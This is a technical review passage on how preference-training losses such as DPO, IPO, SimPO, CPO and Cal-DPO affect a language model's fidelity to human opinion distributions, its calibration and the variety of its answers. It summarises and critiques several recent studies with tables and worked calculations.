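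An experiment on national cultures shows that DPO can succeed on its own labels without clearly improving agreement with people. In *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) trained a separate Llama 3.1 8B adapter (a small set of added parameters) for each of 16 countries. The labels came from the Global Preferences Survey, which scores countries on six traits, including trust, patience and willingness to take risks. In every pair about trust, the more trusting response was labelled as chosen if the country's trust score was zero or higher, and as rejected otherwise.

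The adapters learned these labels well. Reward accuracy on held-out pairs was 94%, meaning that in 94% of pairs the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one was higher than under the reference model. Preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more probable than the rejected one, was again lower, at 82%.

Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues then tested the adapters on 23 questions from the World Values Survey, without naming the country in the prompt. On trust, the countries' ranking by adapter answers correlated at 0.74 with their ranking in the Global Preferences Survey. The seven countries whose labels favoured trust all scored above the other nine. The correlation with human answers to the same questions in those countries was only 0.32, and its 95% interval, from −0.22 to 0.77, is compatible with both no agreement and strong agreement.

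DPO may not be the cause of the weak result. The two surveys' results on trust in these countries were only loosely correlated (0.39, with an interval that also includes zero), so an adapter that reproduced the first survey perfectly could still have ranked the countries differently from the second.

The distance from the human answers, measured by total variation and averaged over countries and questions, gives a different ranking of the set-ups.

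| Set-up | Correlation with the trust scores used for labels | Total variation from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, country not named | not reported | 0.462 |
| Original model, country named | −0.07 | 0.369 |
| DPO adapter, country not named | 0.74 | 0.487 |
| DPO adapter, country named | 0.67 | 0.401 |

The original model with the country's name in the prompt came closest to the human answers, although its trust ranking had no positive correlation with the scores behind the labels. Naming the country reduced the distance from the human answers by about 0.09, while the adapters increased it by about 0.03. That increase is too small to rely on, because Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues could not confirm that all the runs used the same version of the model.

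DPO also could not learn from the labels how divided each country is. Within a country, every pair about a trait favours the same side, whether the country's score on that trait is just above zero or far above it. Mexico and Russia both score below zero on all six traits, so their labels are identical.

### How the answers are read out

Researchers can get a distribution of answers from a model by reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer options, by sampling answers, or by asking it to state the percentages. The choice of method can reverse the conclusion about a model, as it did for Olmo 32B when Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models with a Pew survey. They tested three base models and their post-trained versions against the answers of the public as a whole and of six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human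 answers, which is 0.582 for a uniform guess.

| Model | Answering as individuals, base | Answering as individuals, post-trained | Stating percentages, base | Stating percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Base models were better at answering as individuals, and post-trained models were generally better at estimating the percentages. In the 7B pair, however, the two models' estimates were about equally good by Wasserstein distance, and the base model's were slightly better by total variation. When answering as individuals, the post-trained models repeated much of the same wording, even at a temperature of 1.5. They also roughly doubled the differences between groups, whereas the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

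These results concern post-training as a whole, so they do not isolate the effect of a preference loss. Grief-Albert and colleagues do not determine which stage reduces the variety of answers. In Ziaei's results for Tulu, most of the reduction happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

The four losses change the probabilities of the responses in the training pairs. If those responses are "Yes" and "No", training affects how often the model answers "Yes" when sampled. The pairs do not contain sentences such as "about 70% of people would say yes", so a DPO model could answer "Yes" 99.98% of the time and still state the correct percentage. The predictions for two-answer questions therefore apply to option probabilities and to samples at a temperature of 1, but not to stated percentages.

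The decoding method alone can change both accuracy and fidelity. The table shows this for a single model that gives A a probability of 0.70 on a question where people split 70–30 in favour of A. The model's answers are scored against those of individual respondents.

| Decoding method | Share of answers that are A | Total variation from the human split | Accuracy on individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
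| Sampling at temperature 1 | 70% | 0 | 58% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 77% | 0.07 | 61% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0.30 | 70% |

Sampling from perfect probabilities lowers accuracy by 12 points here, because the model's sampled answer often differs from the respondent's by chance. A drop in accuracy after a change of decoding method therefore does not necessarily mean that the model's knowledge is worse.

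Ziaei found a similar trade-off when testing three methods with GPT-4o on 2,130 of the survey answers. The first method used greedy decoding with the usual prompt. In the second, Ziaei prompted GPT-4o for the answer of one randomly drawn person who fits the description, and sampled at a temperature of 1. In the third, GPT-4o output a probability for each option, and Ziaei drew the answer from those probabilities.

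| GPT-4o | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 51.2% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Random person, sampled | 45.2% | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Stated probabilities | 39.5% | 0.57 | 1.34 |

Stated probabilities gave the lowest accuracy but the best fit to human answers. They also made the answers too varied, especially on the importance of family, where people nearly all agree but the spread ratio rose from 0 to 2.02. On the question about wife-beating, the ratio rose from 0 to 1.02, so GPT-4o could describe a range of opinion that was absent from its greedy answers.

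Reading the option probabilities directly avoids sampling noise but has other problems. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues calculated the probability of each answer code and rescaled them to sum to one. If a model gives "1" a probability of 0.006 and "2" a probability of 0.004, and would otherwise decline to answer, the rescaled split is 60–40 even though the model would almost always decline. The order and labelling of the options can also shift the probabilities, so Grief-Albert and colleagues relied on free-text answers, which a second model then assigned to the survey's options. That step introduces errors too, as the second model agreed only moderately with a human expert (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They report the same main findings when using option probabilities.

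### Matching the split on every question is not enough

Comparing answers one question at a time cannot show whether each simulated person holds stable opinions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested for this stability by comparing simulated Americans with real ones, who mostly gave the same answer when asked again ten days later.

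The simulated opinions were too predictable when the models were given ordinary descriptions of each person. Compared with the human samples, answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated, and party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The newest model tested, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the most extreme on every measure, although answering all the questions at once may have made its answers more consistent. Adjusting the answers to match the public's overall split on each question did not solve the problem. On one survey, the correlations between unrelated issues were still 1.5 times the human level for Qwen and 2.4 times for Gemma, Google's open model.

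Higher temperatures, richer life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes all weakened these correlations, but mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. With Qwen, agreement between a simulated person's first and second answers fell to 33–59% of the human level. When Bang and colleagues sharpened the probabilities so that each simulated person answered consistently, the gains disappeared. Giving each simulated person lasting traits, such as how closely they follow politics and on which issues they disagree with their party, worked better.

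Such noise can distort a comparison of losses. Suppose one loss produces a model in which every simulated person says yes with probability 0.70, and another produces a model in which 70% of the people always say yes. Both match a 70–30 split exactly and have the same total variation, Wasserstein distance and spread ratio. They can be distinguished only by asking the same simulated person a question repeatedly or by asking several related questions.

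## Confidence and variety of answers after training

If 70% of a town's residents want a new stadium, a probability of 0.70 for "yes" describes them accurately, and better knowledge of the town would not move it towards 1. But the question of when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened has only one correct answer, 1932. A model that gives 1932 a probability of 0.70 has incomplete knowledge, and a better-informed model should give it 0.99.

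A model is therefore well calibrated on factual questions if its confidence matches its accuracy, even if its distribution over answers is narrow. Preference training harms calibration on these questions if it raises confidence by more than the gain in accuracy justifies.

### Why preference losses can cause overconfidence

Base models with no post-training are often well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability would be an easy way to reduce the model's prediction loss, so pretraining should already have done it. This explanation applies only if the model can predict how likely each answer is before it starts writing. In their tests, base models were reliably calibrated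 when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in either case, and in one family of Mistral 7B models the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated.

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that DPO does not, because it fits the preference probabilities σ(βh) rather than the output probabilities π(y | x).

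The earlier two-answer calculation also applies to factual questions. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the questions in a group, and answer A is right for 70% of them. The labels for these questions have the same effect on the loss as a 70–30 vote on a single question. With the same settings, the calibration error would be 0.30 for DPO, 0.18 for IPO, 0.03 for SimPO and 0.02 for CPO.

Xie and colleagues also say that DPO needs overconfidence to achieve high preference accuracy. But preference accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on how much higher it scores, and at β = 1 DPO would have no calibration error in this example.

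### Three training methods on the same questions

Xie and colleagues tested their argument by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. On multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the selected option's share of the total probability across the options. On maths and trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

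The table also gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance level.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

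Supervised fine-tuning gave by far the best calibration. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the questions were sorted by confidence into ten equal groups. In the group with the second-lowest confidence, the DPO model's average confidence was 100.0% and its accuracy was 62%. For the supervised model, both figures were 61%.

However, the experiment does not show that DPO made calibration worse, because the starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning and was overconfident, and DPO reduced its calibration error. Xie and colleagues attribute the reduction to higher accuracy, but accuracy rose by only 3.1 points while the error fell by 4.6. On the question set TriviaQA, the error fell from 0.255 to 0.172 even though accuracy also fell slightly.

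The fall in AUROC after DPO comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks barely changed. Unusually, the rejected response in the pairs for maths and trivia answers was an empty string. Such pairs teach the model to prefer a correct answer over no answer, but not over a wrong one.

Xie and colleagues tried only one value of β, and their test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training data. Supervised fine-tuning may keep some of its advantage on other data, since *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that it gave much better calibration than GRPO even on unfamiliar data.

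Better calibration made it easier to control how often a model consulted documents. Xie and colleagues had the models do so whenever their confidence in a TriviaQA answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions for which the original model consulted documents only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. The supervised model's share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the supervised model consulted documents for 58% of questions and gained 18.8 points of accuracy, almost as much as the 19.8 points from consulting them every time.

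### How much overconfidence comes from preference training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. Confident errors, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95, were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. For Mistral 7B, their number rose from 97 to 1,366 and the calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.38.

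Preference training is only one possible cause of this increase, since post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning. Post-training also lowered accuracy on these questions by 8 to 11 points, and a drop in accuracy increases an overconfident model's calibration error even if its confidence stays the same.

The chat format also contributes to the increase in confident errors. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their test on three model pairs gives mixed support for this. Removing the chat format from the post-trained models' prompts eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral 7B, 66% for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B.

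Another of their experiments is more informative about the loss itself. They trained Mistral 7B for several epochs with ordinary DPO and with a version that limits the margin based on the model's entropy. The limit cut confident errors by up to 35%. It has no effect during ordinary training on well-supported preferences, so it helps mainly in long runs. IPO also limits the margin, but its target is the same for every pair, so it might not have the same benefit.

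*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) measured calibration while training Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with several DPO-type losses. Calibration error grew during training, but it grew less with stronger regularisation. The paper also proves that a model that stays close to a well-calibrated base model is also fairly well calibrated. The theorem does not rule out good calibration in a model that moves far from its base, and training improved the calibration of Xie and colleagues' supervised model.

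### Repairing calibration after training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, suspect that overconfidence on factual questions is a side effect of preference collapse, in which a policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the share of people who prefer it warrants. They propose that this leads the model to favour one option in multiple-choice questions too, whether or not it is correct. They tested ways to repair the resulting models, but did not test this explanation by varying the preference training.

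The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-probabilities by a constant and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one. This changes the model's confidence but not its top answer, so accuracy stays the same. With two answers and a reference model that gives both equal probability, a temperature of 1/β exactly undoes DPO's sharpening. At β = 0.1, dividing the log-odds of 8.47 by 10 gives 0.85, or a probability of 0.70. No single temperature can do this for IPO at every vote split, because its log-odds are proportional to 2p − 1 instead of logit(p).

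Their own method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model on the correct answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, medicine and science. A penalty for calibration error made little difference, so the reported version uses only supervised fine-tuning. The table gives results on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets.

| Model and preference training | ECE before repair | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
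|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B, DPO | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3%, 64.1% |
| Olmo 2 7B, DPO | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1%, 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3%, 65.1% |
| Vicuna 7B, RLHF | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4%, 44.8% |

Fine-tuning reduced calibration error more than temperature scaling did on all four models. It changed their win rates on AlpacaEval by at most 1.3 points, so the models kept most of the benefit of preference training.

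Temperature scaling did better in other tests. It had the lower error on all four models when Xiao, Hou and colleagues checked the probabilities of all the options, not just the top one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data, it was slightly ahead on Llama and Vicuna and well behind on the other two. The errors before correction are probably not typical of preference-trained models, because the researchers chose poorly calibrated ones. They left out Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B partly because that model was already reasonably well calibrated.

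A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions. This raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83% on the training datasets but only from 78% to 80% on ARC-Challenge, and its calibration error was 0.090. The higher error looks more like a result of this training method than an unavoidable result of higher accuracy. Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain it with a theory in which perfect calibration is impossible above a certain accuracy, but a model that is right 83% of the time would have zero top-answer calibration error if it reported 83% confidence on every question.

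Both repairs need questions with known answers. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this need by using the pretrained model as the reference. Earlier work fitted the temperature only to questions on which the pretrained and post-trained models agree, because including the rest can make the model underconfident. Luo and colleagues found that including a moderate share of the disagreements can help, and their method weights each one.

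DPO can reduce overconfidence if the preference pairs favour better-calibrated responses. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the chosen and rejected responses make the same claims with different levels of confidence, and the chosen response's confidence better matches whether each claim is correct.

### Recognising its own errors

A model can also show uncertainty by rejecting its own answer when asked to check it. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) tested this in *Forward versus Backward*, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K. They trained one model with DPO to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones, and another to prefer correct verdicts on a proposed answer. Each model then solved test problems and checked its own answers.

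| | Original model | DPO on solutions | DPO on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Share of its own errors flagged | 67.8% | 44.7% | 46.3% |
| Share of correct answers wrongly flagged | 13.4% | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| Test problems | 350 | 350 | 250 |

Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest three explanations for the fall in flagged errors. Training a model to prefer some outputs may reduce the variety of its answers and increase its confidence in whatever it produces. Because all the chosen responses were correct, the model may also have learned to treat its own answers as correct more generally. Low sampling temperatures may have amplified the effect, but they cannot explain it alone, because the original model used the same settings at test time.

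The percentages come from small numbers of errors. The original model flagged 40 of 59 errors, the model trained on solutions 21 of 47, and the model trained on verdicts 19 of 41. Both falls from the original model's rate are a little over two standard errors if the samples are independent. The drop in the number of errors cannot explain the whole fall for the model trained on solutions. Even if the original model had flagged all 12 errors that disappeared, it would still have flagged 28 of the other 47, or 60%.

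The two DPO models seem to have changed differently. When the original model flagged an answer, the answer was wrong 51% of the time. This share fell to 40% after training on solutions but rose to 68% after training on verdicts. The model trained on solutions became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the model trained on verdicts mainly became less likely to flag answers.

### Calibration figures for IPO, SimPO and CPO

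Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) report the only side-by-side calibration figures for DPO, IPO and SimPO in *TUR-DPO*. Their method, also called TUR-DPO, adds a score for each response's logical structure to the DPO loss and gives uncertain pairs less weight. On 7–8B models, they compared it with other losses, including KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad.

| Training | Exact-match accuracy | ECE |
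|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.3% | 0.112 |
| DPO | 58.7% | 0.101 |
| IPO | 58.9% | 0.102 |
| SimPO | 60.1% | 0.106 |
| ORPO | 59.4% | 0.108 |
| KTO | 58.7% | 0.104 |
| TUR-DPO | 62.8% | 0.087 |

TUR-DPO had the lowest calibration error and a lower Brier score than DPO (0.189 against 0.198). When Abas and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels in 30% of pairs, calibration error rose to 0.162 for DPO and 0.124 for TUR-DPO.

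The confidence scores came from a separate verifier and a judge model, so these figures are weak evidence about the models' own probabilities. This may be why supervised fine-tuning has the highest error here, although it had the lowest in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The gaps between DPO, IPO and SimPO are at most 0.005, and the table has no error ranges.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper presents one set of calibration errors for DPO and TUR-DPO both as averages over all tasks and as results on GSM8K. DPO's overall error is 10.1 points, but its error is at most 9.2 points in any of the four confidence ranges.

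Huang and colleagues compared SimPO with variants of DPO and found that SimPO was the most overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.39. This is far above the 0.03 in the two-answer calculation, but that calculation assumes one-token answers and training on the test questions.

Searches found no calibration figure for CPO. In the closest evidence, Chen, Liu and colleagues tested SimPO with a likelihood term but did not measure calibration. The prediction that CPO's likelihood term keeps the model's confidence close to its accuracy is therefore untested.

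### Variety under domain shift

Preference training can also make a model's responses to the same prompt more alike. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* covers this effect in models trained on one kind of text and tested on another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on both Reddit posts and news articles. To measure variety, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1 and calculated how much the summaries differed in meaning. A score of 0 means they all had the same meaning.

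Some runs used synthetic pairs about news articles instead of the Reddit data. In each pair, the chosen summary came from a larger teacher model and the rejected one from the original dataset.

| Training | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| DPO, Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 0.24 |
| ORPO, Reddit | 61.0% | 35.3% | 0.32 |
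| DPO, synthetic news pairs | 95.8% | 78.5% | 0.07–0.08 |
| KTO, synthetic news pairs | 95.4% | 83.0% | 0.07–0.08 |
| ORPO, synthetic news pairs | 96.8% | 82.4% | 0.07–0.08 |

With Reddit data, ORPO kept more variety than DPO, but its win rates were almost the same as those of supervised fine-tuning. It may have kept more variety simply because it changed the model less.

ORPO is only a stand-in for the other losses without a reference model, because its preference term compares odds instead of probabilities and it lacks SimPO's target margin. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) also found that PPO, DPO and KTO reduced variety of meaning relative to supervised fine-tuning, but ORPO did not. Both results would fit a protective effect of ORPO's likelihood term, which CPO shares but SimPO lacks.

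The training data had a larger effect than the choice of loss. With synthetic pairs, all three losses reduced variety to almost nothing, and about 10% of summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of summaries from models trained on Reddit. The teacher used the template 10.5% of the time, so the trained models reproduced it at about the original rate. PPO and GRPO kept more variety with the same synthetic data, at 0.22 and 0.25.

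None of these scores measures distributional fidelity, because there is no target for how much 16 summaries of the same text should differ. On factual questions, low variety is harmless if the repeated answer is correct, but it makes errors harder to detect by sampling. Huang and colleagues found that for 68% of the post-trained models' confident errors, sampling again gave the same false answer. A test based on disagreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models, but only 0.51 for post-trained ones.

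## Losses that train on vote shares or calibrated rewards

Developers can improve the distributional fidelity of preference training without giving up accuracy in two ways. They can give the loss more information by replacing the majority label with the share of votes, or they can keep the labels and change the loss. Many studies do both at once, so their comparisons isolate the effect of the new loss only if the baseline was trained on the same labels.

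### Two ways to use a vote share

Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes the DPO loss for a pair with the DPO loss for the same pair reversed. If a share p of annotators prefers A to B, and h is the change in favour of A since training began, the loss is

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

This is exactly the average of the DPO loss over the individual votes. On a 70–30 pair at β = 0.1, cDPO and DPO trained on every vote therefore both stop at h = 8.47 nats. cDPO improves only on DPO trained on majority labels, under which h would grow without limit.

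*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses the share differently. It replaces the winner's probability with the weighted geometric mean π(A)^p · π(B)^(1−p), and the loser's with π(A)^(1−p) · π(B)^p. In the DPO loss, the effect is to multiply h by 2p − 1:

−log σ(β(2p − 1)h)

Here A is the majority's choice, so the factor runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, and is 0.4 for a 70–30 split. The table shows the pull towards A on a 70–30 pair at β = 0.1, as a percentage of DPO's initial pull with a majority label.

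| h (nats) | DPO, majority label | cDPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 8.47 | 60% | 0% | 33% |
| 20 | 24% | −36% | 25% |
| 50 | 1.3% | −59% | 9.5% |

cDPO and geometric DPO start with the same gradient, which is smaller than that of DPO with a majority label. cDPO's gradient changes sign when the policy's implied preference probability reaches the vote share, but geometric DPO's never does. Once the log-ratio margin exceeds about 20 nats, geometric DPO has a larger gradient than majority-label DPO, because its smaller effective β makes the gradient fade more slowly. Geometric DPO changes how fast the policy learns a pair on which annotators disagree, but it still has no finite optimum on that pair alone.

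The IPO versions differ in the same way. Conservative IPO has the same optimum as IPO trained on every vote. For a pair with a 70–30 vote split in favour of A, this optimum gives A a probability of 0.88 if τ = 0.1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability. Geometric IPO multiplies the whole loss by (2p − 1)² but leaves the target at 5 nats, so it gives A a probability of 0.993 under the same conditions.

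The paper nevertheless prefers geometric averaging, and a small artificial test shows why. The test has 100 possible actions whose reward rises linearly, training data that cluster around actions 20 and 70, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. cDPO fitted the data accurately, but its policy's most probable action had a low reward, whereas DPO and geometric DPO moved probability to actions with high rewards. The paper counts this against cDPO because greedy decoding picks the most probable action. But the test multiplied the data distribution by exp(r), which is the optimum at β = 1. With a smaller β, the same accurately learned reward would also have moved probability towards the better actions.

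### Better at predicting votes, worse at winning

The paper then trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on soft labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. The hard-label runs used the same labels rounded to 0 or 1, so the first two columns of the table differ only in the labels, and the last two only in the loss. The figures are win rates against PaLM 2-L's own responses.

| Data and loss family | Hard labels | Conservative | Geometric |
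|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful conversation, DPO | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Helpful conversation, IPO | 91.1% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| Everyday plans, DPO | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, IPO | 56.2% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| Plans without labels of 0.8 or more, DPO | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans without labels of 0.8 or more, IPO | 47.6% | 52.4% | 54.1% |

Geometric averaging raised the win rate by about 2 points in most rows. Soft labels alone lowered the win rate in five of the six rows, by up to 16 points for cDPO, but raised it by about 5 points for IPO in the last row.

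The methods ranked differently on preference accuracy. All three DPO variants classified pairs well when the responses came from the same sources as the training data. On pairs that included a response from GPT-4, DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6%, while geometric DPO's fell less. cDPO had the best average accuracy over three test sets.

cDPO was therefore the best at predicting preferences and the worst at winning comparisons. Part of the reason may be that cDPO stops earlier at a given β, and a smaller β might have made up the difference. The win rates also favour sharp policies by design. The models always wrote their most probable response, so a faithful spread over several responses could not earn anything, and the judge was the same model that had supplied the labels.

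### Labels that combine several ratings

In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues use the cDPO loss but compute a separate label for each pair. They turn each annotator's rating into a range, such as 0.6 to 0.8 for "A is slightly better". They combine these ranges across annotators, giving less weight to those far from the consensus. They then combine the results across criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, giving more weight to criteria on which annotators agree.

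The label mixes how strongly people prefer a response with how many prefer it, so it is not a vote share. If everyone finds A slightly better, the label is about 0.7, although the vote is unanimous. A lone dissenter may also receive no weight.

The study trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on MultiPref, a dataset with about four human ratings per pair. DPO, IPO and SimPO used majority labels. The tests used 200 pairs on which annotators agreed and 200 on which they disagreed.

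| Training | Accuracy on agreed pairs | Average distance from 50% on disputed pairs | Entropy of sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 0.08 | 6.66 |
| DPO | 79.5% | 0.10 | 5.75 |
| IPO | 84.0% | 0.25 | not reported |
| SimPO | 89.5% | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| FGD-Align | 90.0% | 0.08 | 6.87 |

FGD-Align was 10.5 points more accurate than DPO and gave less extreme probabilities on disputed pairs. It beat SimPO by only one pair out of 200, but SimPO gave one side of a typical disputed pair a 90% chance of winning. This is some of the clearest evidence that two methods can have nearly the same preference accuracy but handle disagreement very differently.

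SimPO's loss may not have caused all of that. The study trained every method for five epochs at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, both above the range Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO. After the first epoch, SimPO's average distance from 50% was only 0.10.

The distance measure is also a weak test of fidelity. Its target is 50% for every disputed pair, whatever the actual split, and the untrained model scored as well on it as FGD-Align. It measures the predicted preference between two stored responses, not how often the model generates either one.

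A second experiment measures the effects of the labels and the loss separately, using ratings from four language models instead of people. DPO reached an accuracy of 78.5% with majority labels and 85.5% with hard labels from the new aggregation method. The soft-label loss raised this to 90.0%. About 60% of the gain came from a better choice of winner, and the rest came from letting the label vary in strength.

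Softening every label equally did not work. On MultiPref, cDPO with a fixed label reached only 71% to 74%, below DPO. (The study lists the fixed values as 0.1 and 0.2, presumably the share given to the rejected response.)

### Tying each reward to a fixed scale

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, keep hard labels and change the loss. Let a_w be the change in the chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference model, and a_l the same for the rejected response. Their loss is

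−log σ(a_w − a_l) + (a_w − 1/(2β))² + (a_l + 1/(2β))²

In Cal-DPO, "calibrated" refers to the scale of the rewards, not to stated confidence. If the true rewards were known, the squared terms would fit each response's log-ratio to its reward divided by β. Preference pairs record only which response was preferred, so Cal-DPO assigns a reward of ½ to every chosen response and −½ to every rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the chosen response, and Cal-DPO assumes this for every pair.

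The squared terms address likelihood displacement directly because they depend on each probability separately. In the earlier example with the answers "No", "Never" and "Yes", IPO's loss was zero for both the policy that mostly answers "No" and the policy that nearly always answers "Yes". At β = 0.1, the squared terms add 19 to the first policy's loss and 272 to the second's.

They also give Cal-DPO a finite optimum. On the two-answer question with an even reference model and β = 0.1, Cal-DPO trained on individual votes that split 70–30 gives A a probability of 0.93, compared with 0.9998 for DPO. With majority labels, Cal-DPO gives A a probability of 0.997, whatever the size of the majority.

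In the experiments, every loss used the same hard labels, so the differences come from the loss and its settings. The first three rows are accuracy scores for a 7B model trained on UltraFeedback. The last two are GPT-4's judgements comparing Pythia 2.8B with its fine-tuned version.

| Test | Before | DPO | IPO | CPO | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, maths problems | 28.1% | 21.8% | 27.1% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
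| IFEval, following instructions | 3.2% | 10.5% | 11.5% | 13.3% | 21.7% |
| ARC, science questions | 58.3% | 61.3% | 60.8% | 57.0% | 63.2% |
| Win rate, summaries | – | 71.2% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Win rate, conversation | – | 69.3% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 73.5% |

Cal-DPO was more accurate than DPO on every test. During training, DPO made the chosen responses less probable than they were under the reference model, while Cal-DPO made them more probable. This fits the explanation that displacement hurts maths. CPO, whose likelihood term also favours the chosen response, came closest to Cal-DPO on both win rates and improved on the starting model on GSM8K. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the policy's probabilities with any target distribution, so their results don't show whether Cal-DPO improves distributional fidelity.

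### Letting preference strength vary

In MixDPO, Imai and colleagues replace DPO's fixed β with a probability distribution and average the predicted preference over it:

−log E[σ(βh)]

Training adjusts the distribution of β together with the policy. They tried two families of distribution, lognormal and gamma. (An unrelated method from 2026 is also called MixDPO.)

This does not remove DPO's sharpening. With the experiments' starting lognormal distribution, the optimum on a 70–30 question is about 7.7 nats, which gives A a probability of 0.9995 if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Learning the distribution could make the policy more or less extreme. The loss depends only on the product βh, so doubling every β and halving every h leaves it unchanged. How extreme the policy becomes therefore depends partly on how fast β and the policy each change during training.

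Each label was a single vote, so richer labels cannot explain any gain. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's responses to 425 prompts with those of the fine-tuned starting model.

| Win rate | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
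| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

PRISM and Community Alignment contain value-laden questions and votes from varied groups of people. The lognormal version of MixDPO matched or beat DPO in every comparison, but only its gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. The gamma version gained 11 to 12 points on PRISM and Community Alignment with Pythia, but lost 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF. DPO ran only at β = 0.1, while MixDPO was tuned over three learning rates for β, so some of the gain may be due to tuning.

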